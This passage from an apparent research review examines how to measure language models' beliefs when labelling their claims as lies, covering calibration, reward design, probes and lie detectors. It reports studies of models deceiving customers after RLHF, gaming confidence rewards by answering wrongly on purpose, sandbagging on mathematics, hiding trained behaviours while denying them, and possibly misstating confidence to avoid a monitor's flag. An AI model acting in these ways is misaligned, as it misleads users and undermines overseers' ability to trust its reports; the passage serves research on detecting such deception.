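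On questions from familiar sources, fine-tuning reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and raised accuracy by one to four points. On the separate test, temperature scaling did about as well as fine-tuning for the Llama model and better for Vicuna, so fine-tuning was clearly better for only two of the four models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, which left a lot of room for improvement. They also tested only multiple-choice questions.

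A variant that also trained the models on the wording of the questions raised accuracy much further, to 83% for the Llama model on familiar sources, but left its ECE at 0.090. Xiao, Hou and colleagues suggest that perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy. This cannot be a strict limit for ordinary ECE, because a model could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A trade-off between accuracy and calibration may still exist for the training methods they used.

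Fine-tuning can make a deception label less reliable in a way that temperature scaling does not, because the model may learn the right answer during the correction. Its low probability for the disputed claim would then be poor evidence that the original model, which made the claim, knew the claim was false.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The usual reward is a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster maximises on average by reporting the probability they really hold. The Brier score becomes such a reward with a minus sign in front. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right and *c* is the stated confidence, then

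expected reward = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on *c*, so the reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, and any other report lowers the reward by (c − p)².

But the last term does depend on *p*, which the model can influence through its choice of answer. The term is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can seldom guarantee a right answer, but it can easily earn the best possible score by deliberately giving a wrong one and stating a confidence of zero.

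To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a right answer. An honest report then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its best answer and reporting its confidence accurately. Wang and colleagues used the same reward when they found that models kept to a few high confidence values. Damani, Puri and colleagues note that an analogous result holds if the Brier score is replaced with another bounded proper scoring rule, but not with the logarithmic score, which doesn't give the model an incentive to be correct.

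Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rewards on small open models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about a set of documents, two of which the researchers had removed at random.

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest report | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
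|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One point, minus the Brier penalty | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| One point, minus twice the Brier penalty | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Doubling the penalty had a more selective effect. The expected reward, 2p² − p, is negative for any *p* between 0 and 0.5, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. The model therefore gains by giving up on any question it has less than an even chance of getting right. Accuracy fell by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected if the model was giving up selectively. The same reward did little damage on two of the other three datasets but brought accuracy close to zero on the third.

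Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Others might give a wrong name with the same confidence. If deception were judged only by whether a model disbelieves its answer, that wrong name would look like a blatant lie, even though the model had openly stated its doubt.

A quiz with a penalty for mistakes also shows why a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so a player gains by answering only if their chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. Suppose the player must state a confidence *c* before learning *t*, and then answers whenever *t* is below *c*. Only the true probability leads to the right decision at every threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz scores over thresholds never gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If each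 threshold is weighted by 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed.

Two rewards can also be highest for the same report but penalize errors differently. The Brier score penalizes overstating confidence by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, and the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. The confidence a model states after such training therefore partly reflects the developer's choice of reward.

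### The base model as a reference

An analyst could also leave the assistant uncorrected and take the belief score from its base model, which is usually better calibrated. This is impossible for most commercial assistants because the developer has not released the base model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues gave the same reason for working only with finished models.

Even with access, a strong objection to this approach is that the base model is a different model from the assistant that made the claim. The assistant may have learned facts after pretraining, or learned to reject errors that the base model repeats. GPT-4, for instance, became much more truthful on common misconceptions after RLHF. If such an assistant repeated a misconception under pressure, the base model might rate the claim as probably true, and the lie would be labelled a sincere error.

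The base model is still useful for comparison. If it agrees with the assistant under a neutral prompt, the belief score is less likely to be a side effect of the reward. If they disagree, the ratio of their probabilities measures how much training changed the answer's probability, but not whether it changed the model's beliefs or only what it tends to write. The version from just before preference training would be a better comparison, because instruction tuning also affects calibration.

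### How the errors change the label

In the leaning case, the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.60, and C and D 0.05 each under a neutral prompt, then asserts A under pressure. G, the neutral probability of its most probable answer minus that of the answer it asserted, is 0.30. The table shows how the label changes if training has distorted the neutral probabilities.

| Distortion | A | B | 1 − b | G | Chance that three neutral answers agree |
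|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Every probability cubed, then rescaled | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 70% |
| Reward for B higher by 2β | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Reward for A higher by 2β | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0 | 45% |

Cubing the probabilities keeps the answers in the same order and adds no information about the question, yet it raises G from 0.30 to 0.78. An uncertain model now looks as if it knew the answer was B and said A anyway. The consistency check from the MASK benchmark does not catch the error, because a sharpened model also gives the same answer more often. Even a power of 2.5, which the temperature in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment would exactly undo, raises G to 0.70.

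A reward for A has the opposite effect. The model now favours A under the neutral prompt as well, so G falls to zero and the label no longer reflects the model's earlier leaning towards B. An advantage of about 0.7β is enough to make A as likely as B. Temperature scaling cannot recover the leaning, since A remains more likely than B at every temperature.

Whether a G of zero is a mistake depends on what the reward taught the model. If people preferred A because they knew it was right, the model may have changed its view, and its assertion would be sincere. If they preferred A for its tone, the model may still hold information favouring B that no longer shows in its output probabilities. Asking the model for P(True) on each option could help tell these cases apart, although preference training may have distorted that score too.

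Rewards can also make an ignorant model look deceptive. A model that starts with 0.25 on each of four options and receives an extra reward of 2β for B ends with 0.71 on B and 0.10 on each of the others. If it then asserts A under pressure, G is 0.61, although the model never had any information about the question. Cubing the probabilities could not cause this on its own, because it leaves an even split unchanged.

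Labels for clear falsehoods are less sensitive to these errors. With 0.02 on A and 0.95 on B, an extra reward of 2β for A lowers G only from 0.93 to 0.71. The same errors therefore affect the labels for guesses and leanings most. An analyst who is unsure of the correction can calculate G under several plausible ones and report the range. For the leaning case, a range from 0.30 to 0.78 would show the uncertainty better than either number alone.

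### Calibrated numbers and beliefs

All of these remedies except the base-model comparison are meant to make a signal agree with the facts, but a deception label requires a signal that agrees with what the model takes to be true. In one test, Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error. It drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Its probabilities matched the facts on average because they no longer carried any information about which answers were correct.

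Calibrating a belief score against the facts can also make it a worse measure of what the model believes. Suppose a model's original probabilities measure its beliefs well, but it holds so many misconceptions in some field that the best-fitting temperature there is 2.5. In the clear falsehood above, with the remaining 0.03 split between C and D, that temperature lowers G from 0.93 to 0.49. The correction improves calibration across the field but makes a blatant lie look like a moderate one.

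Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting calibrated numbers. Calibrated numbers are enough for a developer who wants users to know when to trust an answer, but researchers who want honest models need the credences, because a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual methods would measure those credences.

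Keeling and Street object that token probabilities apply to words, while a credence applies to a claim. The most promising way to get a credence from token probabilities is to divide the probability of "Yes" and its synonyms by the total for "Yes", "No" and their synonyms, much as P(True) does. But the model also gives some probability to words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim too. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". The result also changes with the wording of the question.

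This problem limits precision more than it rules out measurement. Suppose "No" has 15% and irrelevant words have the other 3%. Leaving out "probably" gives a score of 0.82, counting it entirely as "Yes" gives 0.85, and counting it entirely as "No" gives 0.72. An analyst can report this range and average over several wordings. To be useful, a signal has to vary with the credence but doesn't have to equal it exactly, and calibration alone cannot show that the two vary together.

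Keeling and Street raise a different problem for sampled answers, which is that a model's credences, if it has any, should depend on the model and not on the temperature a user chooses. They suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no restriction on which tokens can be picked. This conflicts with temperature scaling. Anthropic's RLHF models looked well calibrated at 2.5, but by Keeling and Street's reasoning the overconfident probabilities at 1 would be the better guide to what the models believed. Their reasoning is stronger for base models, because training fits those models' probabilities at a temperature of 1 to real text. Preference training instead adjusts the probabilities to increase a reward, so it isn't obvious that either temperature shows what an assistant believes.

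They object to stated confidence because the model might have produced a different number on another run. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits, as Merdjanovska and colleagues do, mostly removes this worry. A deeper concern is that nobody had explained how a credence would affect the number. The later experiments on Gemma partly explain how, since changing the model's stored assessment of an answer changed its rating. But this assessment may be an estimate of how people usually rate such answers rather than a credence in the answer itself.

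### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Probes can also be unreliable, even though they do not depend on what the model writes. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. One kind learned from statements labelled true or false and did well on new topics, but it failed when they added negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even when the training data included some negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

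The other kind of probe needed no labels. It looked for a pattern in which the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5. The probes found such patterns easily, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score this method can get. Some had apparently learned which sentence contained the negation. The method cannot supply a graded belief score either, because its training rewards extreme values. A probe that gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 would improve its training score by changing these to 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of the model's confidence.

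Better training data might fix the failure on negations, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would solve the general problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements, "true" almost always coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed". A probe that detects the wrong property would therefore pass the usual tests but fail on popular misconceptions, where an analyst most needs to tell a lie from a sincere error.

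They also explain why a calibrated probe does not necessarily measure credence. Training penalises the probe, not the language model, for inaccurate probabilities. The probe learns to turn whatever information it finds into good predictions of the truth, so the calibration comes from the probe. The model may not combine that information into a degree of confidence at all.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that language models could have beliefs even if all they do is predict the next token. Some critics think this rules beliefs out, but Levinstein and Herrmann reply that those critics confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. Whether a given model does this is largely an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

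### What would count as a belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent results for a claim, its negation, its rewordings and its combinations with other claims.
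- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Calibration is a form of accuracy, which Herrmann and Levinstein argue is not enough by itself. They wrote their four conditions for internal representations, but the three besides accuracy are also reasonable tests of output signals. Matta and colleagues found models accepting several incompatible answers under P(True), which counts against its coherence. The single temperature that worked on three evaluations is modest evidence of uniformity, at least for Anthropic's models, but the P(IK) estimates that lost their calibration on new tasks are evidence against it.

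Coherence may be the most useful of these tests in practice, because the analyst doesn't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. An analyst can run the same check on the disputed claim itself. However, many properties other than truth are also coherent in this sense, as the unlabelled probes showed.

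Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why researchers cannot simply use the standard method for measuring people's credences, which is to pay them according to a proper scoring rule. A person who wants the money does best by reporting the credence they already have. A model cannot receive the money, and money may not motivate it. Training with rewards differs from payment because it changes the model until its reports score well. The model could learn to report a credence it already had, or it could learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Either would improve calibration, but only the first would make the stated number a measure of belief.

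Use is the hardest condition to test because the test requires an intervention. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Kumaran and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they intervened to change Gemma's confidence and so changed how often it declined to answer, though it is not certain that they changed confidence itself.

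Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs improve a deceptive model's performance just as they improve an honest model's, although the two behave quite differently. A signal that measures belief should therefore stay the same when a model switches from informing people to misleading them, even as its answers change. Calibration on ordinary questions cannot test this, because the model has no reason to mislead anyone when it answers them.

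## Tests on models that deceive

Testing whether a belief signal holds steady under deception requires models that mislead people. In Liang and colleagues' virtual shop, RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction led a sales assistant to claim product features that its prompt ruled out. They estimated what the assistant believed and compared this with what it told customers.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

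The comparison uses two numbers for each conversation. The belief score *p* is the probability the model gives to the statement that the product has the feature, read from the first token of its reply to a multiple-choice question. The claim *y* is 1 if the assistant tells the customer that the feature is present and 0 if it says the feature is absent, according to a second language model that reads the reply. The Bullshit Index is

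BI = 1 − |r|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

Here *q* is the share of claims with y = 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the belief scores.

The index is near 0 both for an assistant whose claims follow its beliefs (a correlation *r* near 1) and for one that always claims the opposite of what it believes (*r* near −1), because the formula drops the sign. This is deliberate, since the index is meant to detect indifference to the truth, and a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it. Liang and colleagues use the sign of *r* to tell an honest model from a systematic liar.

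The table applies the formula to four products, using illustrative numbers. The last two rows show what happens if preference training distorts the belief scores of an honest assistant but leaves its claims unchanged.

| Assistant | Belief scores for the four products | Products it claims have the feature | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | Third and fourth | 0.86 | 0.14 |
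| Systematic liar | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | First and second | −0.86 | 0.14 |
| Indifferent | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | First and fourth | 0 | 1 |
| Honest, probabilities cubed and rescaled | 0.00, 0.23, 0.77, 1.00 | Third and fourth | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Honest, reward for "present" higher by 2β | 0.45, 0.83, 0.92, 0.99 | Third and fourth | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Even the honest assistant does not reach zero, because its claims are all-or-nothing and its beliefs are not.

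Liang and colleagues measured an index of 0.379 before RLHF and 0.665 afterwards. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.216 to 0.355, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Distorted probabilities could have contributed. A push towards one answer raises the index, and distortions that vary unpredictably between questions would also raise it by weakening the correlation. Uniform sharpening would have lowered it, as in the fourth row. The two index values correspond to correlations of about 0.62 and 0.34. If the claims stayed the same, random distortion alone could explain the change only if the belief scores before and after training had a correlation as low as about 0.54.

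Liang and colleagues believe that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Their best evidence is that the assistant's claims came to depend less on what its prompt said about the feature. They measured this dependence without belief scores, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Distorted probabilities may have affected the size of the rise in the index, but they cannot explain this fall.

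It is less clear that the assistant became indifferent. A salesperson might check every product and then say it has the feature whether or not it does. This is selective lying, but the index cannot distinguish it from indifference, because claims that never vary carry no information about the salesperson's beliefs. (Strictly, *r* is then undefined, but a few random exceptions would put the index near 1.) After RLHF, the assistant claimed the feature in 97.8% of cases where the prompt confirmed it and in 67.9% where the prompt ruled it out, so the information still had some influence. Either selective lying or indifference could explain the false claims. The difference matters little for labelling a single claim, because asserting a feature with a belief score of 0.05 gives a disbelief of 0.95 in both cases.

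A belief score can miss deception if the claim is literally true. In one example from *Machine Bullshit*, an assistant tells a customer that an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. This is called paltering. The model would give the sentence about past returns a high probability, so its disbelief would be close to zero. An analyst has to score the claim that the customer is likely to infer, such as that the fund is a safe choice. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the quality of the customer's decision. After RLHF, the estimated reduction from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their utility scale, while the reduction from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These estimates depend on a language model's labels for categories on which human annotators often disagreed.

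### Separate questions about belief and commitment

The shop experiment used token probabilities. Asad and colleagues instead asked models to state both their belief in an answer and their commitment to it, and tested whether the two come apart when the answer is deceptive. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The questions came from three benchmarks:

- ThoughtCrime, from which they took 100 ethically charged scenarios with two options each. The models almost never deceived anyone here unless told to give a false answer.
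- DeceptionBench, with 300 scenarios that put a model under pressure or give it conflicting motives.
- MASK, from which they took 334 items about known facts and disinformation.

Each model answered under five system prompts. The table describes the prompts and gives Qwen's results on the MASK items. Belief and commitment are averages over the answers classed as deceptive.

| Prompt | What it requests | Deceptive answers | Belief | Commitment |
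|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer, after reasoning | 27% | 0.255 | 0.462 |
| Persuasive | The correct answer, as persuasively as possible | 28% | 0.393 | 0.612 |
| Plain falsehood | An incorrect answer, stated plainly | 67% | 0.078 | 0.351 |
| Credible falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest | 69% | 0.077 | 0.436 |
| Inflated falsehood | The same, with maximum certainty | 70% | 0.059 | 0.700 |

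The first two prompts do not ask for anything false, so any deception is the model's response to the scenario. Under the neutral prompt, mean belief was 0.255 for Qwen's deceptive answers and 0.714 for its other answers. Commitment differed much less, at 0.462 and 0.631. The gap Γ, commitment minus belief, was positive for deceptive answers and negative for the rest. Asad and colleagues found the same pattern of signs for Qwen and GLM on both MASK and DeceptionBench, although for GLM on DeceptionBench the gap among deceptive answers was only 0.03 to 0.05.

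The request for maximum certainty raised mean commitment in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with the credible falsehood prompt, but changed mean belief by at most 0.035. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its belief in them stayed below 0.08.

Commitment also seems to matter to readers. Asad and colleagues showed people two deceptive answers to the same question and asked which was more likely to influence them. Excluding ties, people picked the answer with the higher commitment score in 37 of 47 comparisons. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a further-trained version, so the answers may have differed in other ways that affected the choice.

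### Who decided which answers were deceptive

Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled the answers in this study. This monitor read the question, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and the benchmark's reference answer, but not the belief and commitment reports. It was told to class an answer as deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. A wrong answer or a harmful recommendation was not enough. Measured against the majority verdict of human annotators, its precision on deceptive answers was 0.94 and its recall was 0.89. Three other language models given the same instructions agreed with it on 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 answers, so the boundary of deception was not entirely clear.

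Reading the model's reasoning lets the monitor separate lies from mistakes, but it also means that the label and the belief score are not independent. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a drug trial failed, decides to report a success, and then rates its own answer as almost certainly incorrect. The monitor's label and the model's rating are both based on the same sentence. Their agreement shows that the rating is consistent with the visible reasoning, but not that the rating would reveal deception without it.

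Asad and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking for the belief rating again in a fresh conversation, which contained the question and the answer but no reasoning, earlier ratings or instructions to deceive. For Qwen and GLM, the new ratings averaged 0.16 to 0.56 for the deceptive answers from the neutral prompt, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers. The difference therefore remains without the reasoning. In this test, though, the model can check the answer against what it knows, much as it would check an answer from someone else.

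The same fresh conversations also produced P(True) scores, and the two measures did not always agree. GLM stated a mean belief of 0.555 in its deceptive answers on DeceptionBench but gave them a mean P(True) of 0.890. Its P(True) for the other answers was 0.933, so that score hardly separated the two groups. Asad and colleagues regard GLM's P(True) as unreliable. That seems reasonable, but they needed the monitor's labels to identify the problem, and an analyst with only the two scores would not know which to trust.

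### How well low belief picks out deception

Asad and colleagues compared the scores as detectors by measuring how well each one ranked deceptive answers above the others when the prompt had not requested a falsehood. The table gives the AUROC for each score. Asad and colleagues say the results cover both the neutral and persuasive prompts, but the numbers of answers match the neutral prompt alone.

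| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK | GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 | 0.504 |
| Γ | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 | 0.476 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 | not available |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 | 0.754 |

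For Qwen and GLM, stated belief was the best detector in every column, ahead of Γ. Subtracting belief from commitment, as Γ does, therefore describes how a deceptive answer differs from an honest one but loses some of the information needed to detect it. For GPT-OSS, token probability did best, but that result is weak because the model produced only 33 deceptive answers on DeceptionBench and gave a usable belief rating for 27 of them.

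The comparison is also unfair to token probabilities. The score in the last row averages the probability of every token the model wrote, including its reasoning and the text of its confidence reports. A fluent lie can consist of highly predictable words. Asad and colleagues did not include a belief score based on token probabilities, which would compare the asserted answer with its rivals under a neutral prompt. The results support stated belief over this average, but not over token probabilities in general.

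The AUROC also groups honest mistakes with correct answers, as answers that the monitor did not class as deceptive. If most answers in that group were correct, a score that only detected false answers would do well without distinguishing lies from honest mistakes. Models reported high belief in some falsehoods that researchers had trained into them, which suggests that the ratings do more than detect falsehood but also that they can fail to expose a false answer.

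Results on two other models are mixed. On MASK, under the neutral prompt, DeepSeek-R1's mean belief was 0.212 in its deceptive answers and 0.836 in its other answers. On DeceptionBench, the monitor classed only about 5% of the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers as deceptive. The model's mean belief in those was 0.893, but that average comes from only seven answers.

### Training that raised commitment and left belief alone

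Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 ThoughtCrime scenarios, each with the unethical option marked as the correct response. The examples contained no confidence reports and no instructions to deceive. They then tested the new version on the other two benchmarks, which were not used in training.

Under the neutral prompt, mean commitment rose by 0.098 on DeceptionBench and 0.106 on MASK, while mean belief changed by 0.002 or less. Among questions that both versions answered deceptively, the share of answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK. Belief was less stable under the persuasive prompt on DeceptionBench, where it fell by 0.092.

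This is another reason for a graded label to record belief and commitment separately. A label based on a single "confidence" question might have gone up or down depending on whether the model interpreted the question as being about belief or commitment.

The trained version could also still recognise deception. When shown one of its own deceptive answers and a definition of deception, it called the answer deceptive 95% of the time on ThoughtCrime and 99% on DeceptionBench, compared with 88% and 95% for the original Qwen. But when asked which of two answers it would be more likely to give, it chose the deceptive one 48% of the time on ThoughtCrime, up from 9% before training, and 74% on DeceptionBench, up from 31%.

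A model that recognises deception in a finished answer may not have recognised it while writing. To test this, Asad and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded while the original Qwen and GPT-OSS judged finished answers. The probes separated deceptive from other answers well, with AUROCs of 0.92 or more on most versions of the test. When the researchers applied the same probes to activations recorded while the models wrote those answers, the results were indistinguishable from those of random directions. The random directions sometimes scored highly, so the test could have missed a real signal. It does not establish whether the low ratings reflect something the model took into account when it answered.

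### Models trained to lie

In most of these experiments, a prompt caused the deception, so removing the prompt removed the cause. When a model has learned to lie in training, the cause is in the model itself and is present in every conversation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether lie detectors that work on prompted lies also work on such models. The three researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems.

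Cooney and colleagues began by questioning earlier tests. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is another colour. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the sentence by reflex. The team reviewed seven families of published models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

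Their own test models came from a procedure with four steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked.
2. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions, some designed to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits.
3. The original model answered these questions with the system prompt in place, and a second language model made small corrections.
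4. They removed the system prompt and trained the model to imitate the corrected answers, including the reasoning.

The 13 resulting models have seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and all are based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind of model invents citations when asked about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. A third believes that the user is female. When asked about the user's gender, it reasons "I do know the user is female", then replies that it has no information about this.

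To verify that the models held the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning clearly expressed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. Translating "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These rates can fall below 100% even when a belief is firm, because a model can often complete a task without using the belief.

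For comparison, the team also built a set of prompted lies. They used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave it one of 64 prompts that led it to lie. Three of their four detectors used token probabilities or activations:

- A classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and looks for a pattern in the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".
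- The Apollo probe, from earlier work by other researchers, which reads activations while the model writes its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, a new method that asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no.

The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

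| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy on trained lies is close to guessing, yet its AUROC is 0.75, so it must have scored many lies above honest answers while most of both fell on the same side of the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set every cut-off to flag 1% of replies to a set of ordinary instructions. A better cut-off would recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one would require examples of the model's lies, which investigators rarely have. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an apparent error in how the code from the original work on this probe set the cut-off. They then found that the probe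 caught 73% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, not the 96% or more first reported.

Training explains only part of the decline. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test on untrained models, using the original system prompt. The unrelated questions and the Apollo probe did badly there too, so this kind of lie seems to have been hard for them to detect regardless of its cause. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the trained models is more likely due to the training.

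None of these detectors directly tests P(True) or stated confidence, and the classifier's log-probabilities come from answers to questions unrelated to the lie. The results are still a reason for caution about scores that researchers have tested mostly on prompted falsehoods. When Asad and colleagues pooled all five prompts, low stated belief reached an AUROC of up to 0.99, but part of that came from the difference between prompts that asked for falsehoods and prompts that did not. Higher capability does not clearly solve the problem. Detection improved with capability across 31 open models, but only on prompted lies, and the trained models were all of similar size.

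### The circularity of verifying belief

The fourth detector was a language model that read each conversation, including the reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, well above the other three. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations whose reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning could detect the lies. They describe the result as partly an artefact of this selection.

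They argue that the problem is general, because a test of a lie detector needs cases in which the model is known to believe the opposite of what it says, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that existing methods can expose, and it leaves out the lies for which a new detector would be most useful.

Researchers can partly avoid this circularity. They can verify the belief with a different method from the one under test, as was done for the two probes and the unrelated questions. They can also supply the fact in the prompt, as in the virtual shop, or look for the belief's effects on unrelated tasks, as with the French translations. Each method selects a different set of lies, so a belief score that passes tests built in several of these ways has better support than one that passes a larger test built in only one way. None of these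 methods can provide an error rate for lies that all of them would miss.

### Confident errors about known facts

An error can also be mislabeled as a lie. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) describes errors that models make with high certainty on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. A seemingly trivial change to the prompt can produce the wrong answer, even though it gives the model no reason to mislead anyone.

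A method that infers beliefs from a neutral prompt cannot distinguish such an error from a knowing falsehood. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.95 and A 0.02 under the neutral prompt, but asserts A after a harmless change in wording. Disbelief is then 0.98 and G is 0.93, the same values as for the clearest lie among the earlier examples. The MASK procedure would also classify the answer as a lie if the neutral answers agreed and the changed prompt was one of its pressure prompts.

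If the model also gives A a high probability when it asserts A in the second conversation, it could be making a sincere error or lying. The change in wording could have temporarily altered which answer it favours. But a model under pressure to say A would give A a high probability too, because these probabilities describe what it is about to write.

A control group is more useful. The analyst can make harmless changes to the neutral prompt, so that it resembles the pressure prompt in length and style, and count how often the model answers wrongly. If it does so in 10% of conversations after harmless changes and 60% under pressure, about one in six of the false answers under pressure would probably have occurred anyway. This corrects the overall rate of lying but does not identify which false answers were errors, so the analyst should treat each label as somewhat uncertain.

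### Whether a deceiving model would report its confidence truthfully

If a model reported its confidence truthfully, asking for its confidence in a false answer would distinguish a sincere error, which it should rate highly, from a lie, which it should rate low. But a model that lies to get a false claim believed also has a reason to misstate its confidence. If a monitor flags every claim with a stated confidence below 30%, a model that assigns its claim a 2% chance of being true can avoid the flag by reporting 80%.

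The low ratings in the study by Asad and colleagues are some evidence that models do not do this by default. This evidence is weakest when the same prompt told the model to give an incorrect answer and then to rate the probability that the answer was correct. An honest low rating was then part of following instructions, and the model had nothing to conceal from the reader.

The cases where no one asked the model to deceive are better evidence, because the model misled someone in response to the scenario and still gave its answer a low rating. But the scenarios put pressure on the model to give a misleading answer, not to rate that answer highly. A press officer might likewise mislead journalists but answer frankly when a colleague asks whether the statement was true. The low ratings show that models can report disbelief in their own claims when they have no reason to hide it.

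The prompt that demanded maximum certainty may not have tested this directly. It told models to report the highest confidence category they could justify, and their stated belief stayed low. But the reply format used the label "Confidence" for commitment and "Truth Confidence" for belief, so a model could reasonably have applied the instruction only to commitment. The words "you can justify" also allow a truthful low rating.

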